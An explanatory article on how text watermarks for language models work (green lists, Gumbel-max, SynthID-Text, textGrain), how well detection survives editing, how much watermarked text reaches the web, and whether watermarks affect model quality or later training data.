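# Whether text watermarks distort AI models and the data later models learn from

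## How a secret key steers a model's choice of words

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording that a language model produces. The company that runs the model keeps a secret key, a long number, and its software uses that key to influence which word comes next wherever several words would do. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone who holds the key can test a passage and estimate whether it came from the model. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has marked the answers of its Gemini chatbot this way since 2024, and that Anthropic announced a watermark for its new Claude models in August 2026.

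People post watermarked text on websites, where AI developers collect text to train new models. Some of the watermarked text enters pretraining, a model's first training on a very large corpus, and some enters fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers already have to think about synthetic text, meaning any text a model wrote, and watermarks raise three more questions. Does the key change the behaviour of the model that carries the watermark? Do models later trained on the text inherit the pattern? (Researchers call watermarked text radioactive when a model trained on it carries a detectable trace.) Does the pattern hurt or help the people who select, filter and weight training data?

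Much depends on exactly what the key does at the moment a word appears, and the published methods differ on this.

### Tokens, probabilities and entropy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 or more. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

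Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and". A model would rarely continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. Suppose that the model gives each of these two words a probability of 0.5, and that each is a single token. Without a watermark, the model uses a random number to choose between them, and over many attempts the two words appear about equally often.

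Entropy measures how much choice the model has at a given point. It is usually calculated as the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all tokens, so a fifty-fifty choice has one bit of entropy, a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08 bits, and a certainty has none. Entropy is near zero after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where only "Mathematica" fits, and in much computer code. A watermark works by steering the model's choice of tokens, so it can do almost nothing in such places.

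### From a key to repeatable random numbers

Without a watermark, the software draws each token using a random number that it then discards. A watermark replaces that number with a pseudo-random one computed from the key and the watermark window, which is the few tokens just before the one the model is about to write. The same key and window always produce the same number, but it looks random to anyone without the key.

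Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, uses a window of four tokens in its published experiments (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). The software passes those tokens and the key through a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length and gives an unrelated number if even one token changes. It then uses this number, called the seed, to compute further pseudo-random values for the candidate tokens.

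If each word counts as one token, the window in the weather sentence is "today was cold and". A sentence that begins "The sea today was cold and" has the same four tokens before its next word, so it produces the same seed and the same values for "overcast" and "grey". Replacing "today" with "yesterday" changes all the values.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit, instead of rolling dice. The moves are as good as random for the players, but an observer who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. The comparison works well for a single game, but if every game started at the same digit, they would all open with the same moves. A watermark similarly repeats its random choices whenever the same window of text recurs under the same key.

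### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the seed to split the vocabulary into a green list of favoured tokens and a red list of the rest. The software adds a fixed amount to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and then samples as usual. Their basic version computes the seed from only the previous token. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), a paper on proving that a text was in a training dataset, gives the general form, in which a secret hash key and the last k tokens determine the split.

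In a simple example, the green list covers half the vocabulary, the boost is 2, and the model would give "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 0.5 each without the watermark. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, so adding 2 to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e², or about 7.39. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, "overcast" gets a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 0.88. If the colours are reversed, it gets about 0.12. If both words have the same colour, the boost cancels out and each keeps its probability of 0.5.

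The move from 0.5 to 0.88 is an example of a tilt, the shift in a token's probability that a fixed key causes after a particular watermark window. Tilts shrink as entropy falls. With the same boost, a word that starts at 0.999 stays above 0.99 even if it is red and every rival is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a harsher version that bans red tokens, but they point out that it could ban "Obama" right after the model writes "Barack".

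### Gumbel-max sampling

A few months earlier, in November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had sketched a scheme that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of the randomness. He presented it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* while working on the problem at OpenAI, and stated the full rule the next spring in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

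Each candidate token has a probability p from the model and a pseudo-random number r, between 0 and 1, from the key and the window. The software picks the token with the largest r^(1/p). If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, the exponent is 2 for both, so the word with the larger r is chosen. If r is 0.62 for "overcast" and 0.35 for "grey", the squares are 0.38 and 0.12, and the software writes "overcast". Nothing in the procedure is left to chance, so it will write "overcast" every time this choice comes up after this window, which raises the word's probability there from 0.5 to 1.

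The exponent gives more likely words an advantage. If the model had given "overcast" a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1, the exponent for "grey" would be 10, and "grey" would need an r of about 0.95 to beat the same 0.62.

A short calculation shows why the rule respects the model's probabilities across keys. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) lies below some value x is x^p. For two words with probabilities p and q, the chance that the first has the higher value is the integral of x^q · p·x^(p−1) from 0 to 1, which equals p / (p + q). Since p and q add up to 1, that is simply p. (The name comes from an equivalent recipe, in which the software adds noise from the so-called Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and takes the largest sum.)

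### SynthID-Text's tournament

Dathathri and colleagues let tokens compete. In the simplest form, with one layer and two candidates, the steps are these:

1. The software draws two candidate tokens from the model's next-token distribution. They may be the same token twice.
2. The seed gives every token a score of 0 or 1, like the toss of a coin.
3. The candidate with the higher score becomes the next token. If the scores are equal, the software picks one of the two candidates at random.

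For the weather sentence, the two draws have four equally likely outcomes: "overcast" twice, "grey" twice, or one of each in either order. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both draws gave "grey", so its probability is 0.75. With the scores reversed it is 0.25, and with equal scores it remains 0.5.

The full method combines such matches into a knockout tournament. A tournament with three layers starts from eight candidates, and each layer uses a fresh set of scores. If one layer raises a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.75, the probability rises to 0.94 if the word also scores higher in the next layer, and falls to 0.56 if its rival does. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers. Running that tournament directly would take about a billion draws, so they also describe a faster implementation that gives the same result. After 30 layers, one word is almost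 certain to be chosen in most fifty-fifty choices, and SynthID-Text then acts much like Gumbel-max.

### The detection test

A detector can check for a green-list watermark using the text and the key, without the model or the prompt. For each token, it recomputes the green list from the window of tokens before it, then counts how many tokens in the text are green. If the green list covers half the vocabulary, about half the tokens should be green in a text written without the key.

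A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens has 30 more than expected without a watermark. The standard deviation of the count is the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.07, so the surplus is about 4.2 standard deviations, a figure known as z. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong in unwatermarked text, is about 1 in 90,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at a z of 4, or roughly 128 green tokens in a 200-token passage. At that threshold, the false-positive rate, the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged, is 3 in 100,000.

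Two hundred choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey" would produce about 138 green tokens, comfortably above the detection threshold. Both words are green a quarter of the time, and only one is green half the time, in which case the model picks it with probability 0.88. Real text offers more candidates at many points and fewer at others. In a test with a boost of 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted an average of 159.5 green tokens per 200, and their detector caught 98.4 per cent of the marked passages. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, often because the model was reproducing a familiar text from memory.

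Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times will contain fifty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

The other two methods use the same logic with different scores. Aaronson adds up log(1 / (1 − r)) for every token in the text. The average term is 1 in unmarked text and 1.5 in Gumbel-max text where every token was a fifty-fifty choice. For SynthID-Text, the simplest score is the average of the zeros and ones, which is 0.5 for unmarked text and 0.625 for fifty-fifty choices under a one-layer tournament. All of these tests are more reliable on longer texts, and they need more tokens when entropy is low. Aaronson told AXRP that halving the average entropy per token roughly quadruples the number of tokens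 his detector needs.

### One key and the average over all keys

Researchers describe Gumbel-max and the two-candidate tournament as distortion-free because they leave the distribution of a single answer unchanged on average over all the keys the company might have drawn. With a particular key, a distortion-free method can still raise a word's probability from 0.5 to 1.

In the one-layer tournament, a quarter of all keys score "overcast" higher than "grey" and raise the probability of "overcast" to 0.75, a quarter score "grey" higher and lower that probability to 0.25, and the remaining half score the two words equally and leave it at 0.5. The average is 0.5. Under Gumbel-max, half the keys give "overcast" a probability of 1 and half give it 0, which also averages to 0.5.

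The green list also averages to 0.5 here, but only because the two words start out equally likely. If "overcast" starts at 0.90 and "grey" at 0.10, the green list lowers the probability of "overcast" more when the word is red than it raises it when the word is green, so the average drops to 0.83. The tournament with two candidates still averages to 0.90. Dathathri and colleagues also offer a stronger setting with more than two candidates per match, which does distort the probabilities. With three candidates, the average drops to 0.88.

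| Method | Probability of "overcast" when the key favours it over "grey" (start: 0.50) | Average over all keys (start: 0.50) | Average over all keys (start: 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, boost of 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| One-layer tournament, two candidates | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Gumbel-max | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The average over keys is the right measure for a person who reads one answer and doesn't know the key. To that reader, the wording is as likely as it would have been without a watermark. But if the company generated a whole training corpus with one key, there is no averaging over keys, and that key makes the same word more likely each time "today was cold and" recurs.

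In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a scheme weakly distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of one answer, and strongly distortion-free if it preserves the joint distribution of many answers. Gumbel-max with one key meets only the weak definition. Two independent completions of the weather sentence agree half the time without a watermark, but always agree under Gumbel-max when they share a key, whichever key it is.

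Wu and colleagues measure the tilt by how much probability a fixed key moves from some tokens to others. For Gumbel-max, the expected amount is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5 for the fifty-fifty choice and close to zero for a near-certain word. They also prove that the tilt is unavoidable when the same key and window recur, because a scheme that moved no probability under a repeated key would be undetectable.

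*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) applies a stricter standard, under which the probabilities must stay close to the original for every key. This standard reverses the ranking and puts green lists ahead of Gumbel-max. A green list with a boost of 2 changes a token's probability by at most a factor of 7.4. Gumbel-max has no such limit, since for a given key it raises one token's probability to 1 and lowers the rest to 0. A watermark that is "distortion-free" for one answer can therefore distort a corpus more than a watermark that is not.

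A company has to keep the number of keys small rather than use a new one for each answer, because the detector must try every key and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With a threshold that wrongly flags 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts under one key, a detector that tried 100,000 independent keys would wrongly flag about 95 per cent of them.

SynthID-Text has a partial remedy called repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the windows it has already used, and when one recurs, it samples the next token without the watermark. In most of the experiments by Dathathri and colleagues, the list lasts for only one answer. That stops a single text from falling into loops, but the next answer starts with an empty list, so the same window produces the same tilt again. Keeping the list permanently would prevent this, but it would require more computation and weaken the signal.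 Nemecek and colleagues describe the remaining effect as a loss of diversity across answers, with no change to any single answer.

### Shifting windows and fixed lists

Text watermarked with one key does favor some words over others, but which words it favors depends on the words just before them. "Overcast" may be favored after "today was cold and", for example, and "grey" after "yesterday was cold and". This variation matters a good deal for what a later model could learn from the text.

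Gumbel-max with one key always picks the same word after a given window. If a corpus contained the choice between "overcast" and "grey" equally often after each of 1,000 different windows, about 500 windows would get "overcast" and about 500 would get "grey". The overall share of "overcast" would be close to 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so someone counting words would see almost nothing. In this sense, Anthropic is right to write that the watermark does not make Claude permanently favour either word. The pattern is visible only if someone compares what follows a particular window with what would have followed it without the watermark.

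The cancellation works less well when windows are short or a few of them dominate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 windows of one token and about 6 × 10¹⁸ windows of four. With one-token windows, the same green list applies after every "and" in the corpus, so some common word pairs become noticeably more frequent. Longer windows hide the pattern better, but edits disrupt them more. If someone changes one token in a text with four-token windows, the detector can no longer reliably detect the watermark in that token or the four after it. Aaronson told AXRP that the sequence should be as long as the expected amount of editing permits, and he had settled on five tokens, the chosen one and the four before it.

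Zhao and colleagues' Unigram watermark has no window. The key fixes one green list, whose tokens get the boost at every step of every text, so the watermark changes how often words occur overall. If "overcast" is on the list and "grey" is not, "overcast" has a probability of 0.88 after all 1,000 windows in the imaginary corpus, and its overall share rises from 50 to 88 per cent. The fixed list also makes the watermark more resistant to editing. Changing a token can affect only that token's colour, whereas with a one-token window it can also affect the next token's colour, and Zhao and colleagues prove that their scheme withstands twice as many edits.

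The drawback is that an outsider can begin to guess the list. Zhao and colleagues tried this on their own scheme. They collected 0.7 million tokens from a watermarked Llama model with 13 billion parameters, compared how often each token appeared there and in human writing, and labelled a token green if the model used it more. The guesses were better than chance but far from reliable, even though the boost was a fairly strong 2. This is surely partly because models and people differ in their vocabulary anyway, so a word the model uses often may not be green. Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the list from time to time. That would also dilute the effect on a training corpus, since a word that gained under one list could lose under the next.

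## Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT: how much watermarked text reaches the web

As of December 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text from their chatbots. Anthropic marks almost everything Claude writes worldwide, while OpenAI marks ChatGPT's answers by default only in the European Union. Much machine-written text on the web therefore still has no watermark, and the watermarked text contains several unrelated patterns made with different keys.

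### The European marking duty

Google began watermarking before any law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI started because of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark the text, images, audio and video it produces in a machine-readable form, so that software can recognise them as artificial.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the European market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the duty. Anthropic signed it in July 2026 and says it has around 190 signatories, including several other major AI developers.

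The law applies to the European market, but text moves freely once someone posts it. Anthropic decided to watermark globally because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI chose a regional rollout. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

### What each company marks

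Google uses SynthID-Text in the Gemini app and on the Gemini website, according to *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?* (2026), a guide for students by the proofreading company Vappingo. The guide does not mention text that other businesses generate through Google's API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. This omission matters because a publisher that puts thousands of articles on the web is more likely to use an API than to copy them from a chat window.

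Anthropic has the widest coverage. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists nineteen models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, all of which watermark text on the company's own products, including its API. Nearly all also watermark text when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The rollout took some months. An earlier version of the list showed several older models without a text watermark, and the rollout on Amazon's Bedrock service was due to finish only on 10 November.

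On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k settings. Temperature makes the next-token distribution flatter or more peaked, and the other two exclude unlikely tokens. Text also carries little of the watermark when Claude only corrects a person's grammar, because Anthropic's watermark can affect only the words Claude chooses. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even if a person wrote the original.

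OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, describes three arrangements. In the EU, OpenAI planned to add the watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex over the following weeks, on both free and paid plans. API customers in any country can turn it on for selected models, but it is off by default. OpenAI was also preparing a version for customers who use its models through cloud partners.

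| Company | Method | On by default | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website | Coverage of the API is unclear |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Worldwide, including the API | Six older models with changed sampling settings; very light edits |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | ChatGPT elsewhere; API customers who have not opted in |

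### textGrain and its entropy budget

With a fixed key, Gumbel-max chooses each word without any randomness. OpenAI's researchers wanted to keep some of the model's ordinary randomness and to state exactly how much of it the watermark removes.

Xiang Li, the first author of their technical paper, explained the idea to 樊 (2026) in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. Suppose that a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Averaged over all the keys, the chance of "warm" is still 50 per cent. With any one key, the software still chooses at random, but with unequal odds.

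Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give the full procedure. Applied to the choice between "overcast" and "grey", it works like this:

1. The key and the watermark window divide the vocabulary into a few blocks. Suppose that "overcast" falls into one block and "grey" into another, so that each block has a probability of 0.5.
2. The software builds a table with a row for each block and, in this example, two columns. It fills the table with pseudo-random scores from the key.
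3. It spreads each block's probability over the two columns so that as much probability as possible lands on high scores. Each row must still add up to 0.5, the block's original probability, and each column must hold half of the total.
4. It selects one column, draws a block according to the probabilities in that column, and then draws a token from the block in the model's usual proportions.

The third step is a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible, except that here the goods are probabilities. Because every row keeps its original total, averaging over the columns gives exactly the probabilities the model would have used without a watermark.

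With no further rule, the best arrangement would put all of "overcast" in one column and all of "grey" in the other, and the key would again decide the word by itself. The entropy budget prevents this. If π is the arrangement in the table, P the model's distribution and H(P) its entropy, the rule is

D(π ‖ P × uniform) ≤ β · H(P)

The left side measures how strongly the word depends on the column, which equals the average entropy the watermark removes. The right side is a fraction β of the model's original entropy. At β = 0, block and column are independent and there is no watermark.

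A fifty-fifty choice has one bit of entropy and a 70:30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark in Li's example, which uses illustrative numbers, uses 12 per cent of the entropy and needs a β of about 0.12. Gumbel-max would use the whole bit. If two people got independent completions of the weather sentence under the same key, their words would match 58 per cent of the time with the 70:30 watermark, 50 per cent without a watermark and 100 per cent with Gumbel-max.

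The tilt is smaller but remains. Unless both words fall into the same block, the same word has a 20-point advantage or disadvantage each time the same window recurs under the same key. A model trained on enough of that text could in principle learn this tilt.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that textGrain's design makes its signal weaker than Gumbel-max's after heavy editing. They consider a text of n tokens in which only a fraction n^(−p) still carries the watermark and the most likely token has a probability of about 1 − n^(−q). As n grows, a detector can succeed with Gumbel-max if 2p + q is below 1, but with textGrain only if p + q is below 1/2.

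For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the likeliest token has a probability of about 0.9, q is 1/4. Ignoring constant factors, about 3 per cent of the tokens would have to keep the watermark for it to be detectable under Gumbel-max, and about 10 per cent under textGrain. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute textGrain's weaker detectability to its fixed number of columns rather than its entropy budget. They construct a simple scheme that removes just as much entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

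### How well the signal survives

OpenAI tested its detector at a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Rijo reports that, in text about psychology, it recognised about 80 per cent of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and about 95 per cent of passages twice as long. OpenAI found substantially lower detection rates for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

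A false positive rate of 1 in 100 is lenient compared with the 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues accepted. If textGrain's scores are normally distributed, a detector that catches 80 per cent of watermarked passages at the 1 per cent rate would catch only about 20 per cent at the stricter rate.

Editing reduces detection more. 樊 reports a test on 400-token passages in which the detector found 92 per cent of the unedited texts, 66 per cent after synonyms replaced 10 per cent of the words, and 17 per cent after synonyms replaced 25 per cent.

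These rates measure the share of passages detected, not how much of the watermark survives in each. A passage can keep much of its watermark and still fall just short of the detector's threshold. Under the same assumption of normally distributed scores, the three rates imply that unedited passages score on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the unmarked average, lightly edited ones 2.7 and heavily edited ones 1.4. The signal therefore keeps about 73 per cent of its original strength after the lighter edit and 37 per cent after the heavier one.

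That estimate is rough, since passages differ in entropy and people don't edit by replacing words at random. But it is the more relevant number for training data, because a model trains on a very large number of passages, while a detector has only a few hundred tokens to work with. A pattern too faint to find in any one passage may still be present across the whole collection.

### Mistral, open-weight models and Chinese labels

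Mistral, the French AI developer, published its watermark on 2 December 2026, the day the European grace period ended. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes a version of Gumbel-max with several sets of keys, called keyrings. The software secretly selects one keyring for each request, so repeated questions no longer produce the same random choices. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, Mistral's detector found 91 to 95 per cent of watermarked answers of 256 tokens.

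Mistral reports that its method beats textGrain and SynthID-Text with a similar loss of diversity. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, though Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison. Each company's tests favour its own method, so neither result is strong evidence of which method is better.

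Mistral tested up to 64 keyrings. Using more keyrings weakens the tilts in a training corpus, because different answers favour different words after the same window. If each of the 64 worked like a single Gumbel-max key, the share of "overcast" after "today was cold and" would typically be within about 6 percentage points of a half, compared with 0 or 100 per cent under one key. However, a published watermark is not necessarily used in a product, and Mistral's customers may be generating plenty of text without one.

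Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Anyone can download their parameters and run the models on their own computer. All the methods discussed so far work in the sampling software, outside the parameters, and a person who downloads a model from Meta or a Chinese developer normally runs it with ordinary sampling software, which adds no watermark. A developer could watermark its own chatbot's answers but would have no control over these copies.

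Whether text generated through Microsoft's services is watermarked depends partly on the model. Claude's text carries Anthropic's watermark when customers generate it through Microsoft Foundry, but we can't infer from this whether Microsoft watermarks text from its own models. It seems safest to treat text from Meta's and Microsoft's models as unwatermarked when estimating how much watermarked text is on the web.

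China has its own marking rules, which require providers to put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files, with details such as the provider's name and a content number. 樊 notes that this label survives a rewrite of the text but is easily lost when someone copies the file or converts it to another format. Text on a web page has usually been copied or converted in this way. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Peking University and elsewhere have tested statistical watermarks on Chinese models, but only in simulations, not on everything the models write.

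### How much new web text is machine-written

Nobody can count machine-written pages directly, so researchers sample pages and run a detector that looks for typical features of AI writing without using a watermark key. The results depend heavily on the sample and on what counts as machine-written.

The marketing firm Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, took 65,000 English-language articles, dated January 2020 to May 2025, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. Graphite labelled an article as AI-generated if a commercial detector attributed most of its text to a model. By late 2024, about half of new articles met that standard.

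Graphite tested the detector on articles from before ChatGPT's release, and it wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of them as AI-generated. It also missed 0.6 per cent of the articles that Graphite generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If those rates held for the whole sample, correcting for them would lower an estimate of 50 per cent only to 48. The real uncertainty is larger, because unedited articles from one model are about the easiest AI text to detect. The sample also contains only articles, so it leaves out forums, shop pages, documentation and much else that ends up in a crawl.

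In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*, the search-data company Ahrefs (2025) examined 900,000 English-language pages that were new in April 2025, one from each website. Using its own detector, it found at least some AI text on 74 per cent of them, but classified only 2.5 per cent as entirely AI-written. Most of the pages mixed human and AI text in unknown proportions.

Counting every page with any AI text also magnifies errors. Suppose a detector checks 20 separate passages on each page and wrongly flags 4 per cent of human-written passages. If its errors were independent, it would find "some AI text" on 56 per cent of pages written entirely by people. Ahrefs's detector may be more accurate, but a figure of this kind is reliable only if the error rate is very low.

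The share of AI-generated articles in newspapers is far below 50 per cent. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector from the company Pangram classed roughly 9 per cent of 186,000 articles from about 1,500 American newspapers as partly or fully AI-generated. Newspapers have editors and reputations to protect, whereas many of the articles in Graphite's sample come from sites that exist mainly to attract search traffic.

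None of the three studies measures the machine-written share of all tokens in a crawl, which would be the most useful number for training data. A page with 2,000 words by a person and a 100-word AI summary counts fully in Ahrefs's 74 per cent, although a model wrote less than 5 per cent of its words. All three studies date from 2025, and since then models have become more common and their text harder to recognise. It seems reasonable to estimate that models write 10 to 50 per cent of new text, with the lower end near the newspaper figure and the upper end near Graphite's.

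### A rough calculation

The watermarked share of a fresh crawl is the product of three numbers: the share of text that models wrote, the share of that text that had a watermark when it was generated, and the share of the watermark pattern that survives editing. This calculation covers only text that is new in December 2026.

The second number, the share of machine-written text that starts out with a watermark, is the hardest to estimate. ChatGPT has a very large number of users, but most live outside the EU. Claude's API output has a watermark by default and OpenAI's does not, and open-weight models add unmarked text in unknown amounts. The low case assumes 10 per cent and the high case 50 per cent, but both figures are guesses.

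For the third number, the low case uses 35 per cent, which is about the share of the signal that remains after a quarter of the words have changed. The high case uses 90 per cent, which would mean most people post the text almost as the model wrote it.

| Rough estimate for new web text | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 10% | 50% |
| Of that, watermarked when generated | 10% | 50% |
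| Of that pattern, surviving edits | 35% | 90% |
| Watermarked share of new text | 0.35% | 22.5% |

The two results differ by a factor of about 64, so they show little more than that a fresh crawl almost certainly contains some watermarked text and is very unlikely to consist mostly of it. A single decision by OpenAI could change these estimates more than better measurements would. If it switched textGrain on by default worldwide, for both ChatGPT and the API, the low case for the second number would no longer be believable.

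A pretraining corpus also contains years of older text. Claude had no watermark before August 2026 and ChatGPT had none before October 2026, so of the three large chatbots, only Gemini could have left one in earlier pages. If a developer assembles 10 trillion tokens and 5 per cent of them are new since the rollout, the new part is 500 billion tokens. It would contain the equivalent of 1.75 billion to 112 billion tokens watermarked at full strength, or about 0.02 to 1.1 per cent of the corpus. This estimate leaves out the older Gemini text.

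Those tokens also don't share one pattern. Anthropic's key cannot be used to detect text from Gemini or ChatGPT, and a window that favours "overcast" under one company's key may favour "grey" under another's. A model trained on the whole corpus would therefore be exposed to several weaker patterns, which partly cancel each other wherever the same window occurs in text from more than one company.

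## Tests of whether a watermark changes the model that carries it

A watermark changes the wording of most answers, but so does running the model a second time. To show that a watermark affects a model's behaviour, a test has to find a larger difference than the one between two runs without a watermark.

For distortion-free methods, theory predicts no such difference on average. In *TextSeal*, a paper on Meta's own watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) state that every complete answer keeps its original probability when averaged over keys, as long as no watermark window recurs within the answer. A model that refuses a certain request nine times in ten would still refuse it at that rate on average. The prediction doesn't cover green-list watermarks or any single key.

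### Google's live test

In the largest test, Google collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini model, with and without SynthID-Text. Dathathri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the ratings. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google published only aggregate results, that nobody outside the company could check them, and that the test covered only the distortion-free setting.

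With so many answers, even a tiny average change would be detectable. Suppose that Google split the answers evenly and that users gave a thumbs-down to 1 per cent of them. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.0045 percentage points, so a rise from 1 to 1.01 per cent would be statistically significant. Rare failures could still go undetected. If spoiling an answer raised its chance of a thumbs-down by 10 percentage points, the watermark could spoil about one answer in 1,100 without producing a significant difference. *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on auditing under the EU AI Act, makes the general point that a confidence interval for an average guarantees nothing about the next item.

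Ratings also depend on what a user can notice. Someone who copies a program from Gemini may not find a bug in it until a day later, and someone who gets help with a harmful request has good reason to rate the answer well. Users also can't see whether other people received the same answer. The live test is good evidence that SynthID-Text doesn't make ordinary answers noticeably worse, but weak evidence about its effects on code, safeguards or variety.

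### A watermark against a new random seed

Nemecek and colleagues ran a much smaller test with a better control. They applied the open-source version of SynthID-Text, in its distortion-free setting, to two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: once without a watermark, once with the watermark and the same random seed, and once without a watermark but with a different seed. Comparing the first and third answers shows how much two ordinary runs differ.

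The researchers decided in advance what would count as no meaningful change. For prose, perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text) had to stay within 5 per cent, and the watermarked answers had to win between 45 and 55 per cent of comparisons by an AI judge. For code, the share of programs that passed their tests had to stay within five percentage points.

| Change compared with the first unwatermarked run | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
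|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of prose, with watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Perplexity of prose, with new seed only | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Programs that passed, with watermark | +0.4 points | −3.1 points |
| Programs that passed, with new seed only | −0.6 points | No comparable change |

The prose results met every condition. The judge called most pairs a tie, and the watermarked answers won 50.1 per cent of comparisons on Gemma and 51.5 per cent on Llama. The watermarked answers matched the first unwatermarked answers in meaning about as closely as the second unwatermarked answers did.

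The code test used 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Gemma's pass rate was 61.8 per cent with the watermark and 61.4 per cent without, while Llama's fell from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent with the watermark. The confidence interval for Llama's drop runs from above zero to slightly over five points, so the drop is probably real for that set-up and could be somewhat larger than measured. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Those programs can't have contributed to the drop, so Llama's pass rate on the programs that did change must have fallen by a little over four points.

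The watermark was hardly detectable in code. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked program, the detector would score the watermarked one higher only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A distortion-free method should have no effect on average over keys, but this prediction assumes that windows don't recur. They often do in code, which could explain Llama's drop. The particular key could also have happened to work badly for that model, and Meta's tests show that the choice of key can matter a lot.

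### Meta's benchmarks and human judges

TextSeal is a version of Gumbel-max that switches between two keys. Sander and colleagues tested it with Qwen 3.5-27B on twelve benchmarks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and common sense. At a temperature of 0.6, the average score was 70.6 per cent both with and without the watermark. At 1.0, it was 69.1 per cent with the watermark and 69.3 without.

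The programming benchmark HumanEval stood out because its score fell from 97.0 to 93.3 per cent at the lower temperature and from 98.2 to 94.5 at the higher one. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the model solved six fewer each time. Sander and colleagues looked at the programs that failed only with the watermark and found that in each one the model had written the function but left out a line that imports a definition the function needs.

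They describe this as a formatting omission rather than faulty reasoning. That is a fair description of the cause, but a program without the import line still doesn't run. Because the same fault recurs, all six failures could come from one unlucky set of pseudo-random values. A model usually opens a block of code with the same few formatting tokens, so the watermark window before the first line is often the same. Under a fixed key, the same values then influence whether the model starts with the import line or the function.

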